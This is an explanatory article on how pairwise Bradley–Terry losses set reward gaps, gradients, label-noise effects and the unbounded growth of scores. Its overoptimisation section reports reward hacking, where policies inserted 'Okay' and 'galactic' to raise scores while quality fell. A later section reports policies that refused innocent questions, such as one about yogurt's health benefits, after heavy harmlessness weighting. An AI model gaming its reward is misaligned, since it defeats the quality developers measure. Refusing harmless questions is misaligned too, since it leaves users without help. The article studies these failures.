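# How pairwise preference losses shape reward gaps, and whether reward models diverge

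## What a reward model learns from pairs of responses

A reward model is a neural network that assigns a number, called a reward or score, to a response to a given prompt. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training language models towards qualities that people recognise easily but struggle to define, such as helpfulness or good style. People compare responses two at a time, the reward model learns scores that fit their choices, and the language model then learns to write responses that score highly. The training data record only which of two responses someone preferred, not what score each deserves, so the size of each score depends on the loss function used to train the reward model.

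Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides the method into three steps. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference data and train a reward model on them. Finally, they optimise the language model, or policy, by sampling its responses to prompts, scoring them with the reward model and making high-scoring responses more likely. InstructGPT, the OpenAI system whose method became the template, used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for the last step.

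### Fitting scores to choices

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. Human annotators usually label which response is preferred, though *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) also lists carefully prompted language models as a common source of labels. One prompt can yield many pairs. For InstructGPT, annotators ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. Lambert explains that these pairs overlap so much that shuffling them into the dataset makes the reward model overfit. Developers therefore usually put all the pairs from one prompt into the same batch and average their losses.

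Most pipelines also discard the strength of the preference. They record the same label whether an annotator finds one response slightly better or far better.

A reward model is usually a language model with an added linear head, a single layer of weights that turns the network's final hidden state (its internal representation of the text) into one number. Developers use the number at the last token of the response as the score and ignore the outputs at earlier tokens. A linear head has no built-in maximum or minimum, so the score can in principle be any real number.

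To connect scores with choices, developers use a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model gives every item a hidden strength p, which must be positive, and sets the probability that item i beats item j to p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score, p = exp(r), turns this into a function of the difference between two scores:

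P(preferred response wins) = σ(r_w − r_l), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Here r_w is the score of the preferred response, r_l is the score of the rejected one, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The difference r_w − r_l is the reward gap, which many papers call the margin.

The loss follows by maximum likelihood. Training looks for the weights that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means maximising the product of these probabilities over all pairs. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and flipping the sign turns maximisation into minimisation. Each pair then contributes

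loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l) = log(1 + exp(−(r_w − r_l))).

The pairwise logistic loss depends on the reward model's scores for the two responses only through the difference between them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes training with this loss as logistic regression on reward differences.

### What the scores mean and what they leave open

Suppose a reward model gives the preferred response a score of 2 and the rejected response a score of 1. The table shows how three changes affect the pair.

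| | Preferred | Rejected | Reward gap | Probability of the recorded choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 10 added to both | 12 | 11 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| Both doubled | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| Scores swapped | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 |

Adding 10 to both scores changes neither the probability nor the loss. Doubling them keeps the same response ranked higher but raises the predicted probability that it is preferred from 73% to 88%. Swapping the original scores misranks the pair, which makes the gap negative and more than quadruples the loss. At a gap of zero the loss is log 2, about 0.69. As the gap widens, the loss keeps falling towards zero without reaching it, so for a single pair on its own, no finite gap minimizes the loss.

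The constant can also differ from prompt to prompt, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) concludes that a score of 0.8 has no stable meaning across prompts, sets of candidates or training checkpoints. The data don't support the claim that a response scoring 5 on a cooking question is better than one scoring 3 on a legal question.

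Scale is different because it determines the rate of agreement the model predicts. If 73 of every 100 annotators prefer the first response, the best-fitting gap is almost exactly 1, and a gap of 2 overstates the agreement. A calibration test can detect this error because it compares the predicted probabilities with the observed rates. An accuracy test only counts how many held-out pairs the model ranks correctly, so doubling every score doesn't change the result. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends judging reward models by both tests and by the behaviour of the policies they produce, instead of reading a raw score as an absolute measure of value. When a dataset has only one vote per pair, the model has to infer the rate of agreement from other pairs that look similar.

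The Bradley–Terry model also simplifies how people choose. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the model has no category for ties, assumes transitive preferences (anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C), and compresses every dimension of quality into one number. *Reward Lightning* (2026), a paper on video generation, reports that standard Bradley–Terry training often leaves sizeable reward gaps between two videos that annotators consider equally good, so its reward model uses an extended loss with a separate probability for a tie.

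### Optimising a policy against the scores

Once the reward model is ready, developers usually freeze it and train the policy to raise its score. They rarely let the policy pursue the score alone. The usual objective, which the policy maximises, is

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting policy).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from its starting distribution. For distributions P and Q, it is the sum over all responses of P × log(P / Q), and it equals zero when the two are identical. The coefficient β sets how strongly this divergence is penalized.

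Suppose a policy chooses between two responses that score 2 and 1, and the starting policy picks each half of the time. Choosing the better response 90% of the time raises the average reward from 1.5 to 1.9, a gain of 0.4, with a KL divergence of about 0.37 from the starting policy. The penalty is β times this divergence, so the gain exceeds it when β is 0.1 (a penalty of about 0.04) but not when β is 2 (about 0.74). Adding a constant to both scores doesn't change the gain, because it raises every policy's average reward by the same amount. Doubling the scores doubles the gain and leaves the penalty unchanged.

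Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training algorithm, explicitly removes the constant specific to each prompt. It samples several responses to the prompt and subtracts their mean reward from each response's reward.

Best-of-n sampling uses the same scores without changing the policy's weights. It samples n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. This still optimises against the reward model, since a larger n selects more strongly for high scores, but Lambert notes that it shifts the distribution of responses much less in KL divergence than reinforcement learning does.

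In all these procedures, the learned score is a proxy reward, which stands in for the quality that developers want. Researchers compare it with a gold reward. In a controlled experiment, the gold reward is whatever the experimenters treat as true, often a larger reward model that labels the training pairs for a smaller one. Overoptimisation means pushing the proxy reward past the point where the gold reward stops rising or starts to fall. It differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and worse on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy can raise its proxy reward on new prompts too, while the gold reward stays flat or falls.

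Reward hacking is behaviour by the policy that earns a high proxy reward without the quality the reward was meant to measure. Some papers, including *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), use the term interchangeably with overoptimisation. The distinction is useful because overoptimisation refers to how a measurement changes as optimisation continues, rather than to the policy's behaviour.

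*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that showed both overoptimisation and reward hacking. A 35-billion-parameter language model was trained for 200 steps against Bradley–Terry reward models, in one run for clinical counselling and in another for creative writing. The reward scores climbed steadily, but benchmark scores fell. The counselling policy peaked at 3.69 on MindEval, an external benchmark for mental health conversations, and finished at 3.37. The writing policy fell from 58.9 to 54.8 on a separate benchmark. These declines are a sign of overoptimisation, although a benchmark only estimates true quality. Reward hacking was also visible in the text. The share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, and by the end almost every story contained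 the word "galactic", regardless of the prompt.

### Three meanings of "diverge"

The question whether reward models diverge can mean three things, and an answer to one of them settles little about the others.

A reward model's scores may grow without limit during its own training, before it is used to train a policy. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training language models, calls Bradley–Terry scores "unbounded and noisy", but unbounded scores need not keep growing. We can prove mathematically when the loss keeps falling as gaps widen, but we have to measure how wide the gaps become in practice, where, according to Lambert, developers most commonly make a single pass over the data to avoid overfitting.

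A learned reward may also differ from the true one. Testing for this requires a gold reward or a credible substitute, and the result depends on which responses are tested, because a reward model can be accurate on its training responses and wrong on those an optimised policy produces. A reward model can mislead a policy even without large reward gaps. For example, adding a small bonus for length to every response can do this if the policy has enough freedom to write longer ones.

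Finally, two reward models may fit the same data and disagree elsewhere. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten scoring heads on a shared base, each trained independently on one preference dataset. On four groups of benchmark prompts, the variance of the ten scores for the same response ranged from 3 to 14. These are raw scores, so some of the variance could come from constants that differ between heads and shift all of a head's scores for a prompt without changing how it ranks the responses. Comparing the heads' score gaps on the same pairs of responses would remove these constants.

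*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes policies that were trained with a heavy weight on harmlessness and refused innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training rewarded these refusals, while a second reward model, not used in training, penalised them. The two may have learned from different preference data, so the case does not show that the same pairs can produce conflicting rewards.

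Disagreement between reward models can also signal departure from the true reward. Lambert recounts a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues split a preference dataset in half and trained a reward model on each half. They optimised a policy against one model and tracked its score on the other. After roughly 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first model no longer carried over to the second. The comparison needs no gold reward, but if both halves share a bias, both models can give high scores to the same bad response.

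### Where pairwise reward models remain in use

Developers now use two alternatives alongside learned reward models. For mathematics and code, they mostly use checkable rewards, in which a program compares the answer with a known result or runs tests. Baldo and colleagues observe that developers can optimise against such rewards for much longer than against preference models. However, many open-ended tasks have no result that a program can check.

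For those tasks, several large developers have turned to generative reward models, which are language models that write out a judgement instead of giving only a score. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports dropping scalar reward models and having the policy network itself judge responses against written criteria. NVIDIA used a generative reward model in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) to compare each response with a fixed response from another model. Mistral's *Ministral 3* (2026) uses a text-based model that reads two responses and predicts which one people would prefer.

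Whether this is an improvement depends partly on the test. NVIDIA's earlier report, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), cites several studies to support the view that generative reward models generalise better than Bradley–Terry models and reduce the risk of reward hacking. Lambert writes that generative reward models tend to trail existing reward models on reward-model benchmarks. Both could be true, since a benchmark of fixed pairs does not test a reward model while a policy is being optimised against it. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that outcome reward models, a loose term for networks that score a finished response, give low-variance signals but are easier to hack, whereas generative ones are harder to hack but vary more. It combines several kinds of signal for this reason.

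Scalar models trained on pairs remain common where quality is a matter of taste. The *Rufus-Air* recipe uses an open Bradley–Terry model for open-ended responses and subtracts a length penalty. For image generation, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, trained a scalar model with a single linear head on about 5 million human votes, in one pass over the data. When they optimised an image generator against that score alone, the score kept rising while image quality levelled off and then declined, so they added written criteria and detectors for known exploits.

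The loss is also used beyond scalar reward models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a generative reward model that compares responses with a fixed reference. Its training includes a log-sigmoid loss on preference pairs, similar to the one used for scalar reward models.

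## The gradient of a single pair

Training changes a reward model's weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. For a single preference pair, the size of the step depends on how poorly the model predicts the recorded choice and on how sensitive the reward gap is to the weights.

### From the loss to the update

Let d stand for the reward gap, r_w − r_l, and θ for all the weights of the model. The loss is L = log(1 + exp(−d)). Differentiating it with respect to the gap gives

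dL/dd = −exp(−d) / (1 + exp(−d)) = −1 / (1 + exp(d)) = −σ(−d).

The gap itself depends on the weights, so the chain rule gives

∇L = −σ(−d) ∇d, with ∇d = ∇r_w − ∇r_l,

where ∇ collects the derivatives with respect to every weight. Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple η of this gradient, which means adding ησ(−d)∇d to θ. The multiple η is the learning rate. If the step is small enough, it widens the gap even when the model already ranks the pair correctly.

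The pair's error weight is σ(−d). It equals 1 − σ(d), the probability that the model assigns to the opposite of the annotator's choice.

| Reward gap d | Probability of the recorded choice | Error weight σ(−d) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.982 | 4.02 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.881 | 2.13 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

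Updates therefore favour misranked pairs, but the error weight levels off as the gap becomes more negative. Between a gap of −2 and a gap of −4, the loss almost doubles, while the weight rises by about a tenth. *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* (2021) states that the slope of the logistic loss is −1/2 at zero and never exceeds 1 in size. For large positive gaps, each extra unit of gap divides the weight by about 2.7, but the weight never reaches zero.

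In *Planning to Learn*, Osband (2026) interprets the logistic loss as the total error weight a pair would accumulate if its reward gap rose forever from its current value at one unit per unit of time. For a pair with a gap of −4, the total is 4.02, most of which accumulates before the gap reaches zero. Osband works with image classifiers, but the formula is the same, with the log-odds of the correct label in place of the reward gap.

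### Misranked pairs weigh more than near-ties

Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, gives the correct formula for the gradient but incorrectly states that it is largest when the two responses have similar scores. The error weight is 0.5 at a tie and 0.98 for a pair misranked by 4. The statement holds only among pairs that the model already ranks correctly. *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025) accurately describes the weight as large when the estimated probability of the human's choice is low.

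The logistic loss weights a pair by 1 − p, where p is the predicted probability of the recorded choice. Training that maximises p directly, instead of log p, weights the pair by p(1 − p), which peaks at a tie (p = 0.5). Osband compares two examples with p = 0.9 and p = 0.01. The first has about nine times the weight of the second under p(1 − p) (0.09 against 0.01), while the second has about ten times the weight of the first under 1 − p (0.99 against 0.1).

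### The same gap under other losses

*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) treats reward learning as binary classification, in which the sign of the gap is the prediction. Many loss functions can then replace the logistic one, provided they slope downwards at zero, so that training on a tied pair raises the preferred response's reward above the other's. The next table compares the push on the gap, which is the negative of the loss's slope. A negative push narrows the gap.

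| Reward gap d | Logistic, log(1 + e^(−d)) | Hinge, max(0, 1 − d) | Exponential, e^(−d) | Squared, (d − 1)² | Sigmoid, σ(−d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.982 | 1 | 54.6 | 10 | 0.018 |
| −2 | 0.881 | 1 | 7.4 | 6 | 0.105 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0 | 0.135 | −2 | 0.105 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0 | 0.018 | −6 | 0.018 |
| 8 | 0.0003 | 0 | 0.0003 | −14 | 0.0003 |

Under the exponential loss, the gradient from a pair misranked by 4 is 55 times as large as that from a tied pair, so a few bad labels can dominate a batch. Under the logistic loss, it is less than twice as large. The two losses have almost identical gradients for correctly ranked pairs with wide gaps.

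The hinge loss has a constant gradient until the gap reaches 1 and zero gradient beyond that. The squared loss pulls every gap towards 1, including wider ones, so it penalises a correct gap of 8 more heavily than a wrong gap of −4.

Tang and colleagues match three of these losses to methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the logistic loss, SLiC the hinge loss and IPO the squared loss. In these methods, the score of a response is a multiple of log(π/π₀), where π and π₀ are the response's probabilities under the current policy and a fixed reference policy, respectively. The results for DPO's error weight therefore also apply to reward models.

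### Equal errors, unequal updates

The other factor in the gradient, ∇d, is easiest to work out for the linear head. Let h_w and h_l be the final hidden states of the preferred and rejected responses, u the weights of the head and b its constant term. Then r = u·h + b, and the gap is d = u·(h_w − h_l), since b cancels. Differentiating with respect to u leaves h_w − h_l, so the gradient descent step moves the head's weights in proportion to

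σ(−d)(h_w − h_l).

The length of this vector is the error weight times the representation distance, ‖h_w − h_l‖. If two pairs have equal errors, the pair whose hidden states are further apart therefore produces the larger update.

Suppose two pairs are both tied, with distances of 10 and 1. Their gradients at the head have lengths of 5 and 0.5. The changes in their gaps differ even more, because the change in u is proportional to the distance and is then multiplied by h_w − h_l, so the change in the gap grows with the square of the distance. With a learning rate of 0.01, one step on the head widens the first gap by 0.5 and the second by 0.005.

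A correctly ranked pair can produce a larger head gradient than a misranked pair if its distance is large enough. For example, a gap of 2 and a distance of 10 give a gradient of length 1.2, while a gap of −2 and a distance of 1 give 0.9.

*When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) identifies this imbalance, measures it on benchmark pairs and illustrates it with two examples. In the first, one response refuses a harmful request and the other complies, so the texts have little in common and their hidden states are far apart. In the second, the responses contain nearly the same code, but one has a logical error. Their hidden states are close together, and the update is weak even though the error determines which response is right.

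For the layers below the head, Xie and colleagues derive an upper bound rather than an equality. They assume that when two hidden states are close, they also respond similarly to a change in the network's weights. The size of the whole gradient is then at most a constant times the error weight times the distance between the two states. The assumption is fairly strong, because two different texts can have similar final states that depend on the weights in different ways.

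Whether the imbalance does harm depends on the labels. Xie and colleagues argue that in well-curated data, close pairs often capture the distinctions that are hard for a model. But *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that labels may become noisy when the two responses are too similar. Strengthening the updates from close pairs would then also strengthen the noise. Gradient clipping, a standard safeguard against oversized steps, usually doesn't correct the imbalance, because it shrinks the whole batch's gradient and leaves each pair's share unchanged.

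### The late pull of mislabelled pairs

Suppose an annotator misclicks, and the dataset lists the worse response as preferred. At the start of training, the model scores both responses about equally, so the pair has a weight of 0.5, like most others. As the model learns from the correctly labelled majority, it comes to score the better response higher, say by 4. Measured against the wrong label, the gap is −4 and the weight is 0.98. A correctly labelled pair with the same separation has a weight of only 0.018. The ratio of the weights is exactly e⁴, so if the pairs are otherwise alike, the mislabelled pair contributes as much to the gradient as about 55 correctly labelled ones.

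In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) proved that a linear classifier learns from the correct labels before it memorizes the wrong ones. The proof covers data drawn from two overlapping clouds of points, with almost as many dimensions as examples and a fraction of the labels wrong. Early in training all examples have similar weights, so the correct majority sets the direction, and accuracy improves even on the mislabelled examples. Meanwhile the weights of the correct examples shrink and those of the wrong ones grow, and with enough further training the classifier fits every wrong label. They saw the same pattern in a deep network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, with 40% of the labels flipped at random. The network first predicted the true class for many mislabelled images and later switched to the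 wrong one.

A reward model can only memorise a wrong label if it can distinguish that pair from similar pairs with correct labels. If it can't, the two groups pull the same gap in opposite directions. With a fraction ε of wrong labels, the average push is

(1 − ε)σ(−d) − εσ(d) = σ(−d) − ε,

which reaches zero when the predicted probability is 1 − ε. At an error rate of 20%, the gap settles at about 1.4. In this case wrong labels keep the gap finite, though smaller than the true preference would justify. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, prove a matching result for DPO: random flips move the best-fitting probability towards one half, in proportion to the flip rate. They cite studies that put the share of noisy preferences at 20–40%, with both human and machine annotators.

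Large networks can often tell individual pairs apart. Cohere's *Command A* (2025) reports that its reward models memorised heavily and that their performance collapsed on a second pass over the same data. The pull of wrong labels late in training would cause this collapse, but so would memorising correctly labelled pairs, and the report doesn't separate the two. *PaTaRM* (2025) tests label noise more directly by retraining a Bradley–Terry reward model on randomly flipped preferences. The model fitted the noisy data, its peak performance fell steadily as the noise increased, and in the end it ranked responses no better than chance.

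In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) reach the seemingly opposite conclusion that reward models use their capacity for memorising on easy pairs instead of hard ones. They trained a one-billion-parameter reward model on 25 overlapping subsets of each of two preference datasets. For each pair, they compared the predicted probability of the human's choice when the pair was in the training data and when it was held out. The difference between the two probabilities was strongly associated with how much people preferred one response to the other.

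However, the error weight depends on the model's reward gap, not on how strongly people feel. A pair that is easy for people can start near a tie for the model, with a weight near 0.5. Strength of preference barely predicted performance on held-out pairs, which suggests that the model often failed to recognise easy pairs until it had trained on them. In one of the two datasets, the training objective also used the users' ratings, which may account for part of the association. The models also scored longer responses higher by default, and the pairs they had to memorise were often those in which people had preferred a very short answer, which fits the late pull well.

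### Reducing the weight of badly misranked pairs

Since the late pull comes from the shape of the error weight, a different shape can weaken it. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, study losses for which ℓ(d) + ℓ(−d) is a constant K. The sigmoid loss in the table above is one of them, with K = 1. If a fraction ε of labels flip at random, the expected loss is

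(1 − ε)ℓ(d) + εℓ(−d) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(d) + εK.

As long as ε is below one half, the expected loss on noisy labels is the clean loss multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant, so the same reward model minimises both. The logistic loss lacks this property because ℓ(d) + ℓ(−d) keeps growing as the gap d widens in either direction.

The argument holds only if the flip rate does not depend on the content of the pair. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that real noise varies from pair to pair because annotators disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts.

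A symmetric loss also has a drawback, since it treats a wrong label the same way as a correct label that the model hasn't learned yet. The sigmoid loss equals 1 − p, so its gradient has the weight p(1 − p) that Osband tested. On ImageNet, an image dataset with 1,000 classes, a classifier trained with this weight reached an expected accuracy of 4.2%, compared with 62% for the logistic form. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it did worse than the logistic form when the labels were clean but better once 20% or more of them were wrong.

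The failure seen on ImageNet is probably less of a risk for preference pairs. With 1,000 classes, an untrained model gives the correct class a probability of about 0.001, where p(1 − p) is almost zero. An untrained reward model starts near p = 0.5, where p(1 − p) is highest.

Liang and colleagues propose a compromise for DPO in which a pair's gradient weight rises as the pair approaches a tie and peaks when the model slightly favours the rejected response. The weight then falls as the model favours that response more strongly, though not to zero. A parameter α sets how far it falls. At α = 10, the weight of a badly misranked pair levels off at about a third of the peak.

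### How a gap grows over time

To see how quickly training widens a gap, consider one pair on its own and treat training as continuous. Let t be the learning rate times the number of steps. The weights then change at the rate σ(−d)∇d. The gap changes at that rate multiplied by its own sensitivity to the weights, which gives

d′ = c σ(−d) = c / (1 + e^d), where c = ‖∇d‖².

Suppose c is constant. This is exactly true when only the linear head is training, because c is then the squared representation distance. Multiplying both sides by 1 + e^d and integrating from d = 0 gives

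d + e^d = 1 + ct.

*Constant Stepsize Local GD for Logistic Regression* (2025) solves the same one-example case using the Lambert W function, the inverse of x·e^x. For large t, e^d is much larger than d, so the gap d is close to the natural logarithm of ct.

| Amount of training, ct | Reward gap d | Error weight |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.0010 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 0.0001 |

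Each tenfold increase in training adds about 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10, to the gap. The gap has no upper limit, but it soon grows very slowly. Correcting an error is much faster. A pair that starts with a gap of −4 reaches a tie at ct = 5. Going from a tie to +4 takes a further 58 units of ct, and going from +4 to +8 takes about 2,900 more.

How the gap grows depends on how the loss behaves at wide gaps. The exponential loss gives d = log(1 + ct), almost the same growth as the logistic loss. The sigmoid loss also approaches log(ct), so its tolerance of wrong labels doesn't stop the growth. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) works out an example with a steeper tail, in which the gradient shrinks roughly as exp(−d^ν) for some ν above 1. The gap then grows as the logarithm raised to the power 1/ν. With ν = 2, the gap reaches only about 3 by the time the logistic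 loss would bring it to 9.2. Under the hinge loss the gap stops at 1, and under the squared loss it approaches 1.

Changing the target probability can also stop the gap from growing. *Command A* trains on soft labels, which give the preferred response a probability q of winning instead of treating the choice as certain. The push becomes q − σ(d), which is zero at d = log(q / (1 − q)). The report sets q at 0.999 for its most reliable pairs, for a target gap of 6.9, and at 0.5 for ties, for a target gap of zero.

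Reward models usually train on each pair only once, in a single pass over the data. The law then applies to a pair only to the extent that training on many similar pairs also widens its gap.

Nor does c stay constant when the whole network trains. The hidden states of the two responses can move apart, which increases c and strengthens every later update. The solution keeps its form, except that the total of c accumulated over time replaces ct:

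d + e^d = 1 + ∫c dt.

Because the gap follows the logarithm of this total, even large increases in c have a modest effect. Doubling c throughout training adds only about 0.7 to a wide gap. When c is constant, each tenfold increase in training time adds about 2.3. If c grows in proportion to the gap, as in a simple model whose gap is the product of two trainable numbers, each tenfold increase adds about 2.6 near a gap of 9. If c grows in proportion to time, each tenfold increase adds about 4.6. The gap would widen at a constant speed only if c grew about as fast as e^d, enough to cancel the decline in the error weight.

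## When the loss has no finite minimum

Training data limit the reward gap between two responses if annotators disagree about which is better, or if the pair belongs to a cycle of preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. If the data contain no disagreements or cycles and the model can fit every label, the pairwise logistic loss has no finite minimum, and further training keeps widening the gaps.

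### One pair, many votes

Suppose many annotators judge the same two responses and a fraction p of them prefer the first. Let d be the first response's score minus the second's. The average loss is

p log(1 + e^(−d)) + (1 − p) log(1 + e^d).

As with a soft label of p, the push on the gap is p − σ(d), so the votes on the two sides balance at

d = log(p / (1 − p)).

| Share preferring the first response, p | Balancing gap | Average loss at that gap |
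|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.75 | 1.1 | 0.56 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.33 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.06 |
| 1 | infinite | approaches 0 |

A single vote changes the balancing gap far more near unanimity than in the middle of the range. With 100 annotators, increasing the number who prefer the first response from 75 to 76 raises the gap from 1.10 to 1.15. Increasing it from 99 to 100 raises the gap from 4.6 to infinity.

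Small samples are often unanimous even when the population is divided. If 80% of all annotators would prefer the first response, the right gap is 1.4. But three randomly chosen annotators all agree 52% of the time, and a single annotator's vote is always unanimous. When the votes are unanimous, the gap that fits them best is infinite, and occasionally it has the wrong sign.

### Ford's condition for a table of comparisons

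With more than two items, a unanimous result between two of them need not produce an infinite gap, because other comparisons can keep the gap finite. Lester Ford worked out in 1957 exactly when finite estimates exist. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, explain his condition in terms of sports teams. The estimates are finite if and only if the teams cannot be split into two groups such that one group won every game between them.

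Suppose three responses are compared once per pair, and A beats B, B beats C and A beats C. A won every comparison against the other two, so the condition fails. If A, B and C have scores s, 0 and −s, the gaps are s, s and 2s. The total loss is 0.75 at s = 1 and 0.013 at s = 5, and it keeps falling as s grows.

If we add one more vote, in which C beats A, a chain of wins leads from each response to every other, and the loss has a minimum at s = 0.42. All three gaps are now finite, even though the new vote compares only A and C. The gap between A and C is 0.84, and the other two are 0.42 each.

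Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, explains why the condition is necessary. If one group won every game against the other, the likelihood rises each time we double the strength of every member of the winning group. Each doubling adds log 2 to those members' scores, so the gaps between the groups widen while the gaps within each group stay the same.

The condition is also sufficient. Suppose i outscores j by a large amount D, but a chain of wins leads from j back to i. The gaps along that chain must add up to −D. With m items, the chain has at most m − 1 links, so at least one recorded win has a gap of −D/(m − 1) or lower. The loss on that win grows with D, so the best fit cannot have an infinite gap.

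In mixed cases, some gaps stay finite while others diverge. If A and B each beat the other once and both always beat C, the gap between A and B settles at zero while their gaps over C grow without limit. Butler and Whelan note that if no chain of comparisons connects two items in either direction, the data leave the probability between them arbitrary. Responses to different prompts are usually unconnected in this way, so adding a different constant to each prompt's scores doesn't change the loss.

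### Why preference data are usually separable

Ford's condition assumes that each item's score can be set independently. Reward models calculate scores from text, so the relevant condition comes from logistic regression, where Albert and Anderson (1984) distinguished three cases. Butler and Whelan apply these terms to paired comparisons. Under complete separation, some setting of the parameters gives every recorded winner a higher score than the loser. Under quasi-complete separation, some setting scores no loser above its winner, but only by leaving some pairs tied. All other data fall under overlap, the only case in which finite estimates are guaranteed.

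For a linear head on frozen hidden states, the reward gap in pair n is d_n = u·x_n, where u holds the head's weights and x_n = h_w − h_l is the difference between the pair's two hidden states. The data are completely separable if a single u makes every gap positive. Scaling up that u then drives the total loss toward zero.

Preference data contain few contradictions that could prevent this. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a public contest between language models. The arena compared 130 models in more than 1.7 million votes, so each model took part in over 26,000 comparisons on average. In a typical reward-modelling dataset, each response appears in only one comparison. If every response had a free score, Ford's condition would fail for every pair. It would also fail if one annotator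 ranked nine responses, because the 36 resulting pairs would contain no cycle and the top response would win all its comparisons, as A did above.

Whether a model can separate the data depends on its flexibility. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) proves that data are separable whenever the input vectors are linearly independent, because one can then solve a system of linear equations that sets every gap to exactly 1. Linear independence requires at least as many dimensions as pairs, so a frozen hidden state with 4,096 dimensions can guarantee separation this way for at most 4,096 pairs. InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts, at six or more pairs each, gave about 200,000 pairs.

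Training the whole network removes this restriction, because the network can move the hidden states to suit the labels. Cohere's *Command A* reports memorisation, and *PaTaRM* reports a fit to randomly flipped labels, which suggests that large reward models can do this. Opposite labels on the same pair would still prevent separation, but most datasets save money by having only one annotator judge each pair. The labels are therefore usually separable, but they would not be if a second annotator judged every pair, because the two would often disagree.

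### The growth of gaps on separable data

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves a theorem about how gradient descent behaves in this situation. The theorem covers linear predictors without a constant term. It applies directly to a reward model with frozen hidden states, because the head's constant cancels out of every reward gap. The data points are the difference vectors x_n, all with the same label.

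Let t be the number of steps. For separable data, a small enough fixed learning rate and any starting point, the weights of the head follow

u(t) = û log t + ρ(t).

Here û is the shortest vector that gives every training pair a gap of at least 1. It points in the maximum-margin direction, which means that among all heads of a given length, the one in this direction makes the smallest gap as large as possible. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset and grows no faster than log log t for the rest. The theorem has four consequences.

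- The weights grow in proportion to log t.
- Every training gap goes to infinity, at a rate of about (û·x_n) log t.
- The training loss falls as 1/t.
- The direction of the weights approaches the maximum-margin direction at a rate of only 1/log t.

Between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000, the 1/t rate shrinks by a factor of 1,000, while the 1/log t rate only halves. The training loss can therefore appear to have converged long before the ranking stops changing.

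The proof begins by showing that training has no finite resting point. Take a vector u* that ranks every pair correctly. The component of the loss gradient along u* is

−Σ σ(−d_n)(u*·x_n),

and every term in this sum is negative at any finite setting of the weights. The gradient therefore never reaches zero. Yet gradient descent on a smooth loss, with small enough steps, must bring the gradient towards zero. The only way to do that is for every error weight σ(−d_n) to vanish, which requires every gap to go to infinity.

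The next step is to find the direction of the head's weights. At wide gaps, a pair's error weight is almost exactly e^(−d_n), so a pair with a gap of 10 has about 150 times the error weight of one with a gap of 15. As the head's weights grow, nearly all of each update therefore comes from the pairs with the smallest gaps, known as support vectors. The head's weights thus become a sum of these pairs' difference vectors with positive coefficients, which is the condition that characterises û.

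The growth is logarithmic because that rate matches the size of the updates. If the weights equal û log t, the smallest gaps equal log t and their error weights equal 1/t. Each step then adds an amount proportional to 1/t, and the sum of these amounts grows as log t. Most of the full proof consists of bounding the errors in these approximations.

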